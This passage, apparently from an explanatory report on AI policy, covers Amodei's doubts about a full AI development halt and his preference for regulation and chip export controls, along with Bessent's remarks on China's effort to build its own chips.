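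Amodei doubts that a full halt would last. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he says a temporary one might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he prefers measures such as national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on copying the abilities of existing models. Export controls do not need the agreement of the country they target, but they give it a reason to do without foreign chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If it succeeds, the countries that control today's chip supply will no longer be able to slow its progress on their own.
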